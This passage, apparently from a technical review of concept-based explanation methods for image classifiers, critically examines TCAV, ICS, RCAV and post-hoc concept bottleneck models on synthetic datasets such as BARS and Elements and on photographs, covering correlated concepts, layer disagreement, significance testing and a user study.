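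The linear probe's steady rise is clearer evidence of the effect of correlation than the CAV scores are. Rane and colleagues made this comparison at the network's last two layers, where raw TCAV scores tend to be 0 or 1 for any direction, and their rescaling converts both values to the maximum score. Some of the high CAV scores may therefore have nothing to do with the correlation. Adding a lens could also change the output of a network trained only on images without one, because an unfamiliar shape can still affect the output. Comparing the network's outputs for the same photographs with and without the lens would show whether this happens.

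Ordinary probe sets contain such correlations even when nobody adds them deliberately. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers on a ResNet50's activations to recognise 148 kinds of object. For each object, such as a horse, they then collected pictures without horses that the classifier had mistaken for horse pictures, and trained a second classifier to recognise those. Although their training pictures didn't contain the object itself, the second classifiers recognised the objects with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the normal classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, but some of that similarity comes from the procedure, because the second classifier was trained on the first one's mistakes. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence because it was measured on new pictures.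 Much of what a CAV for "horse" detects may therefore be things that appear alongside horses, such as fields and fences.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes identify concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in their training data reaches 0.5, and get worse after that. The 60/40 bars have a correlation of only 0.2, but a probe can still identify colour while its direction leans slightly towards orientation. When the network doesn't use a concept, a slight lean is enough to decide the sign.

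A TCAV score therefore depends on which probe images are used. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, warns that concept explanations depend heavily on this choice, and Nicolson and colleagues designed their Elements images so that researchers can control the training set and the probe set separately. As a remedy that needs no new images, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking all the images for a CAV from a single class. It warns that otherwise a CAV made by subtracting averages will point towards a mixture of the concept and whatever correlates with it.

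In the network with two activations, comparing green vertical bars with red vertical bars gives a CAV of exactly (0, 1), however biased the set is. The sensitivity to colour then falls from 1.25 to 0 in the network trained on balanced bars, and from 1.42 to 0.22 in the network trained on biased bars. The remaining 0.22 is correct, because that network does have a small colour weight.

Restricting the probe set to melanoma pictures removes only the correlations between concepts that arise through the class label. Rane and colleagues also added a timestamp to some of the pictures with a lens and examined a network that had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. The ordinary CAV's share for the timestamp ranged from 0.5% to 11% across probe sets. Using only melanoma pictures would not have separated the timestamp from the lens, because the timestamps would still have appeared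 on pictures with a lens.

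## Do other synthetic datasets and natural images bear out these results?

The errors found on BARS and BAM also appear in other image sets, though few of these sets have an answer as certain as the one for the bars. In the synthetic set Elements, TCAV can give opposite results from one layer to the next, and it gives a high score to a colour that often appears with a shape. On photographs, concept scores often look sensible, but hardly anyone has checked them by editing the pictures.

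### Four objects per picture

Nicolson and colleagues published Elements in 2024 and revised the study in 2025. Each picture is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects. In the standard version, each object has one of six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spots or diagonal stripes). Its size, brightness and position also vary. The 153 classes are all the combinations of two or three of the properties colour, shape and texture, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". A picture belongs to every class that at least one of its objects fits.

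They ask three questions about a network: whether it represents a concept, whether it uses that concept, and how it represents correlated concepts. The second can be answered from the network's accuracy. A network can't recognise striped triangles by looking for stripes and triangles separately, because an image may contain a striped square and a solid triangle. Their network, which has six convolutional layers, got 99.98% of the validation labels right, so it must combine the texture and shape of the same object.

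This is good evidence that the network uses the relevant concepts but, as with BAM, weaker evidence that it ignores the others. Nicolson and colleagues argue from accuracy. Because a program draws the pictures, they could instead have recoloured an object and compared the outputs, as Schrouff and colleagues did with the bars.

### Layers that disagree

In TCAV's results, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The negative result makes more sense, because an object can't be both a cross and a square. Linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer tested, so poor encoding of shape doesn't explain the disagreement.

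Colour changed sign with depth on BARS in the same way. The disagreement on Elements isn't a by-product of the last convolutional layer, where every CAV has to score exactly 0 or 1, because Nicolson and colleagues left that layer out.

They explain it by asking when two CAVs in different layers could mean the same thing. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of the earlier layer into those of the later one. A step along the earlier CAV, $v_1$, would have to produce exactly a step along the later one, $v_2$, on every picture:

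$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 .$$

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if $f$ is linear, apart from a component that repeats with period $v_1$. Ordinary networks aren't like that. Most use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 2 to an activation raises the ReLU's output by 2 if the activation starts at 3, but only by 1 if it starts at −1.

TCAV does not need two directions to be exactly equal, since directions that differ a little can still give sensitivities of the same sign. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how often results from different layers conflict. If $p$ is the share of layers at which a concept scores higher than the average for random CAVs, their consistency score is $2\,|p - 0.5|$, which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split.

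The average score was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, tested with 16 concepts and 6 classes, so on average about 92% or 93% of the layers agreed with the majority. But 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, which means that in those cases at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. An analyst who tests only one layer can't tell whether the concept is one of these.

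Testing several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, reveals such conflicts, but scores that match across layers can still be wrong. A network that gives colour a tiny weight of the same sign at every layer would get the same exaggerated score at each one.

### Is the high score for red an error?

To study correlated concepts, Nicolson and colleagues made three versions of a simpler dataset with three colours and four shapes. In the first, every combination is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red. In the third, all triangles are red and no other shape is, so the two concepts always occur together.

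The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for different colours often pointed away from each other. An object has only one colour, so moving towards red also means moving away from blue and green.

In the first version, TCAV worked well for the class "striped triangles". Only "striped" and "triangle" scored high at several layers. But the standard was more lenient than on BARS. Nicolson and colleagues expected the other concepts to score low or to fail the significance test, so a score of 0 for "red" would count as correct, even though red is irrelevant to whether an object is a striped triangle.

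In the second version, "red" scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle and so probably didn't use red. I don't think that follows. In this version every red object is a triangle, so a network that treated red as a sign of a triangle would never be wrong. It would need shape to recognize the blue and green triangles, but it could use color as well. Testing the network on a picture of a red striped square would help settle this. If the network classified the square as a striped triangle, TCAV's high score for red would be correct.

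The probe set may also have raised the score. To train the CAV for "red", Nicolson and colleagues used pictures of four red objects, with shapes and textures that occur in the dataset. In the second version, these pictures can contain only triangles, so the CAV for "red" would partly be a CAV for "triangle", regardless of what the network had learned.

Position can affect a CAV in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and learned separate CAVs from stripes on the left and stripes on the right. The left-hand CAV scored high for that class, while the right-hand one often did no better than random CAVs. These scores are correct and useful if the analyst knows where the stripes were, but an analyst who hadn't noticed that all the probe images had stripes on the right could conclude that stripes don't matter for the class.

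As a check for convolutional networks, they suggest arranging the CAV's entries on the layer's grid and computing the length of the vector at each location. Locations with a length near zero contribute almost nothing to the score. Neither BARS nor BAM tests for this problem, because both place the bar or object at random.

### High accuracy from random concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts which concepts a picture contains, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The post-hoc kind starts from an already trained network and leaves it unchanged. It converts the network's activations into concept scores, usually with one direction per concept, and trains a small classifier on the scores. These directions play the same role as CAVs.

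Such a model can be accurate even if its concepts are not sound. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by replacing the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions. Models with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

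Random directions work because together they preserve the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the two "concepts" are $c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2$ and $c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2$. A picture with activations (5, 5) gets the scores 15 and 10. The classifier can recover $a_1 = (c_1 + 2c_2)/7$ and $a_2 = (3c_1 - c_2)/7$ from these scores, and then classify the picture as the original network would. Calling the two scores "red" and "vertical" would not change the accuracy.

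The same holds in larger layers if the activations lie in a subspace with $m$ dimensions. Let the columns of $U$ be a basis for it, and let $P$ be a random matrix with at least $m$ rows. Then the scores $c = Pa$ determine the activations:

$$a = U(PU)^{+} c ,$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that aren't square.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then used Elements to test the directions. The task was to sort pictures that each showed one object into 36 classes, one for each combination of colour, shape and texture. They learned the concepts from several kinds of picture and several sources of labels. The last column of the table gives the accuracy when a fixed, correct rule replaces the trained classifier, so accuracy depends on whether the concepts labelled "red", "striped" and "square" actually represent those properties.

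| How they learned the concepts | Cosine with the true direction | Concept accuracy in the task | Class accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Task pictures, 25% random label noise | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
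| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO match images with text and can label pictures automatically. With labels from Grounding DINO, the correct rule hardly did better than guessing, which would be right one time in 36. With a trained classifier, accuracy was 0.99 or 1.00 in every row.

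The row for abstract patterns matters most for TCAV, because analysts often learn the direction for a concept such as "striped" from pictures of textures and then apply it to pictures of animals. The directions learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on those patterns but about 62 degrees away from the true ones. A CAV's accuracy on the kind of images it was learned from is therefore weak evidence that it represents the concept in the images the network classifies.

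The cosine isn't a reliable measure either. In the row with random noise, the directions were almost perpendicular to the true ones but still recognised 98% of the concepts. Part of the gap may come from the training method, which differed between the first four rows and the last four. Still, two nearly perpendicular directions can both recognise a concept, and the network's output may rise along one and fall along the other.

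### Changing the texture of a shirt

The best kind of known answer for testing TCAV itself is a measured one, as with the repainted bars. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) measured one for individual pictures in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. They replaced the surface of each garment in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with a texture. T-shirts got spirals, other shirts got zigzags, and the remaining clothes got dots or stripes. After training a network, they blended the texture of a spiral T-shirt 10% of the way towards zigzag and recorded the change in the prediction, which is the known answer for that picture.

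They did the same with microscope images of lymph nodes from the CAMELYON16 dataset. Before training, they raised the contrast of all the cancerous tissue so that the network could use contrast as a clue. They then measured how its predictions responded to a 3% change in contrast.

Their own method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), takes a step of fixed length $\alpha$ along the CAV and measures the change in the probability of class $k$:

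$$s(x) = h_k\big(f_l(x) + \alpha v_C\big) - h_k\big(f_l(x)\big) .$$

This is close to the concept-removing version of integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which steps away from the concept instead of towards it. Pfau and colleagues score a class by taking the share of pictures on which the change isn't negative and subtracting 0.5, so a neutral concept scores 0.

| | RCAV | TCAV | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
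| Clothing: pairs of pictures in the right order | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Clothing: area under the ROC curve | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Tissue: pairs of pictures in the right order | 92% | 45% | 50% |

The first and third rows show how often the method correctly picked the more sensitive of two pictures. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a picture from the most sensitive quarter gets a higher score than one from the rest.

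The tissue result that makes TCAV look useless comes from a single layer. At three deeper layers, TCAV put 68% to 70% of the pairs in the right order and RCAV 83% to 91%, so RCAV was still better, but by a much smaller margin. RCAV wasn't reliable everywhere either, since it found nothing at most layers on the clothing.

Pfau and colleagues attribute the improvement to RCAV's longer step, which takes in curvature that a derivative misses. Their results suggest that it came instead from keeping the size of the change. Steps of 0.1, 1 and 10 changed the probability by an average of 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002, so on average the output was almost linear over that range. Even with a step of 0.1, RCAV put 81% of the tissue pairs in the right order, against 45% for TCAV at the same layer. They describe their TCAV score as a cosine similarity, which discards the length of the gradient, while RCAV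 measures the size of the change as a probability, the same scale as the known answer. Much of the error on BARS also came from discarding size.

They also compared the activations of each picture before and after the change. If a new texture always moved the activations the same way, a single direction would describe all the shifts. According to their figures, the best single direction accounted for 24% to 44% of the shifts for textures and 37% to 84% for contrast, depending on the layer. These numbers are somewhat uncertain because the formula they print gives the share that the direction doesn't account for. At least for textures, no single CAV could have matched the edit's effect on the network.

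### False positives without a known answer

RCAV also tests significance differently. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels, train a CAV on each shuffled set, and count how many of these CAVs score at least as far from neutral as the real one. They compared the two methods on an ImageNet network, using pairs of concept and class that seem unrelated (colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark"), and counted every significant result as a false positive.

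TCAV gave a false positive every time. RCAV's false-positive rate was 5% for colour and 13% for texture, and 0% for both after a correction for multiple tests. Most of the difference between the methods came from the significance test each one used. On the shark, before the correction, TCAV's rate fell from 100% to 60% with the shuffled-label test, and RCAV's rose from 13% to 93% with a t-test.

Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether these results are false. Great white sharks have no stripes, so a network might well treat stripes as evidence against a great white, which would be a real influence. A stricter test can also reject true results. Close to the output, nearly every CAV scores at one extreme or the other, whether its labels are real or shuffled, so no concept can pass the test there.

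On BARS, colour was still significant at two of the three layers when compared with shuffled-label CAVs, so shuffling does not remove the problem there either.

### Neckties and skin lesions

*E-TCAV* argues that photographs with known correlations are a better test than synthetic images because facial attributes are more complex and closer to what people use TCAV for. Its example is CelebA, where 99.35% of people with blonde hair wear no necktie, so a model can use neckties as a shortcut for hair colour. "Necktie" should therefore score low for "blonde" and high for "not blonde".

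It did score high for "not blonde". With CAVs computed by subtracting one average from another, the score was 1.000 at all 15 layers tested, five in each of three networks. With CAVs from support vector machines, it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 and wasn't significant at three layers. *E-TCAV* concludes that both kinds of CAV point in the right direction.

The 99.35% figure is hard to interpret unless we also know what share of people with other hair colors wear no tie. If that share is also above 90%, the absence of a tie is only weak evidence of blonde hair. A score of 1 doesn't show that the network relies on ties, because even a small weight produces that score if its sign is consistent. Since the test only distinguishes high scores from low ones, a coin toss would have passed it half the time.

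*E-TCAV* also recommends saving time by computing scores only at the layer just before the final linear step. Nicolson and colleagues avoid this kind of layer because every CAV scores 0 or 1 there. The recommendation rests on earlier layers mostly agreeing with this one, where agreement means that the scores are close. If a stable CAV scores 1 at the recommended layer, a correct neutral score of 0.5 at an earlier layer therefore counts as disagreement. Agreement was also much weaker on ImageNet. In a ResNet50 with CAVs computed from averages, it fell from 1.00 at the nearest layer to 0.24 four layers further back.

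Nicolson and colleagues' test on medical photographs shows that agreement can mean little. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and tested concepts from skin images that experts had labelled. For many medical concepts, the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular features counted towards "malignant", as doctors would expect.

The CAVs behind these scores were poor, with concept classifiers that were right only 50% to 65% of the time when the negative images were random. Using images in which the experts had marked the concept as absent raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but then opposite concepts often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures", for instance, was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared their negative images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of scores had a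 meaningful interpretation, although the scores alone would have looked convincing.

### ICS on zebras and basketball

Schrouff and colleagues also applied ICS to ImageNet photographs, with a white image as the reference point. For zebras, "striped", "zebra" and "horse" scored high. The sign-based score was 0.18 for "dotted" and 0.0002 for "zigzagged", which would mean that both concepts count against the prediction "zebra". But their ICS scores overlapped with those of shuffled-label CAVs, which suggests that they hardly matter. In three hand-picked photographs, the score for "striped" rose and the score for "horse" fell as the camera got closer to the animal.

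For basketball, the sign-based score was 1 for the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, so it couldn't rank them. ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey. For the players' perceived gender and race, the sign-based scores were 0.85 and 0.91, while ICS couldn't distinguish either concept from shuffled-label CAVs.

The result doesn't establish that this network ignores race. The linear classifier for race was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other game concepts, and a badly estimated CAV lowers an ICS score whether or not the network uses the concept. Schrouff and colleagues also looked at a few hand-picked photographs and write that their result is "not a proof that this model is not biased".

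All of this is plausible, but the original argument for TCAV also rested on plausibility. Nobody removed the hoop from a photograph or replaced a zebra's stripes with zigzags to see how the network's output would change.

### What 78 people could predict

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people. They recruited 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners, showed them 40 images and asked whether an ImageNet network would label each one "zebra". Everyone received background on the network, including its overall accuracy and a few example predictions. One group got no explanation, another got ICS scores for the class as a whole, and the third group got both the class scores and the scores for each image.

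| | No explanation (27 people) | Class scores (28 people) | Class and image scores (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Network right | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| People disagreed about the label | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Network wrong | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The scores for individual images helped people correctly predict what the network would do on about five more of the 40 images, and people who saw them agreed with one another more often. The class scores didn't help, perhaps because, as Schrouff and colleagues point out, they are the same for every image. The gain wasn't statistically significant on the images the network got wrong, where an explanation would be most useful, but there were only 11 of these.

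The study shows that ICS scores contain information about the prediction, but not that they identify the right concepts, because the size of the scores alone can reveal the prediction. ICS adds up changes in the probability of "zebra" between the reference point and the image. If that probability is near zero at both, there is usually little change to attribute to any concept. In the study's example of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, every concept scored zero and the network predicted "not zebra". A participant could have guessed that prediction without reading the concept names.

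Some participants seem to have thought along these lines, since they asked whether they could read scores of zero as a negative prediction. A fourth group with shuffled concept names would have shown how much the names contributed. If that group had also reached 0.82, the improvement would not have depended on correct names such as "stripes" or "horse".

### Does failing an easy test predict failing a hard one?

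Yang and Kim addressed the objection that results on pasted dogs may not carry over to real photographs. They argued that BAM is the easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder tests too, but passing it does not guarantee that a method is right about real images.

Simpler pictures don't always make an easier test, although the first claim assumes they do. RCAV did much better on lymph node tissue than on small pictures of clothes. TCAV gave contradictory results across layers more often on Elements than on ImageNet. Grounding DINO had difficulty detecting coloured shapes on a white background, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to its training on natural images. A method's failure on synthetic pictures may therefore be due more to the pictures than to the method.

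Whether a failure on BARS carries over to other images depends on its cause. TCAV's sign-based score overstates a small, steady sensitivity because it counts signs and ignores magnitudes. This follows from the formula, so it applies to networks trained on photographs as well as those trained on bars. How often it leads to a wrong verdict depends on how often ordinary networks have small, steady sensitivities to concepts they ignore. BARS can't be used to estimate this because it has only two concepts and small networks.

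The second claim has better support. ICS separated relevant from irrelevant colours at every layer on BARS, but on BAM, with a black image as the reference point, its scores were close to zero in the middle layers. TCAV gave sensible scores on the balanced version of Elements, but the score for red became doubtful when only triangles could be red, although the pictures looked much the same.

Photographs provide similar evidence. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, by Kumar and Ahuja, examines methods that find their own concepts in a network and assign each one an importance. Earlier evaluations had rated several of these methods as faithful. Kumar and Ahuja first tested those evaluations by replacing the importances with random numbers. One evaluation still gave a perfect score because its calculation never used the importances.

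For their own test, they multiply the strength of each concept in a picture by its importance, add up the products, and compare the sums with the network's outputs for all classes. This doesn't require knowing which concepts matter. On photographs of 101 kinds of object, the concepts from a method called ICE predicted the network's top class 98.9% of the time, but 63% of the total probability would have had to move between classes to match the network's outputs. The best method they tested still misplaced about 20%.

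This test doesn't apply to TCAV, which scores whichever concepts the analyst chooses; those concepts aren't meant to account for the whole output. The test also works only at the network's final layer and relies on the assumption that people combine concepts by simple addition. Within those limits, researchers can use it to reject an explanation of a real photograph without knowing the right one.
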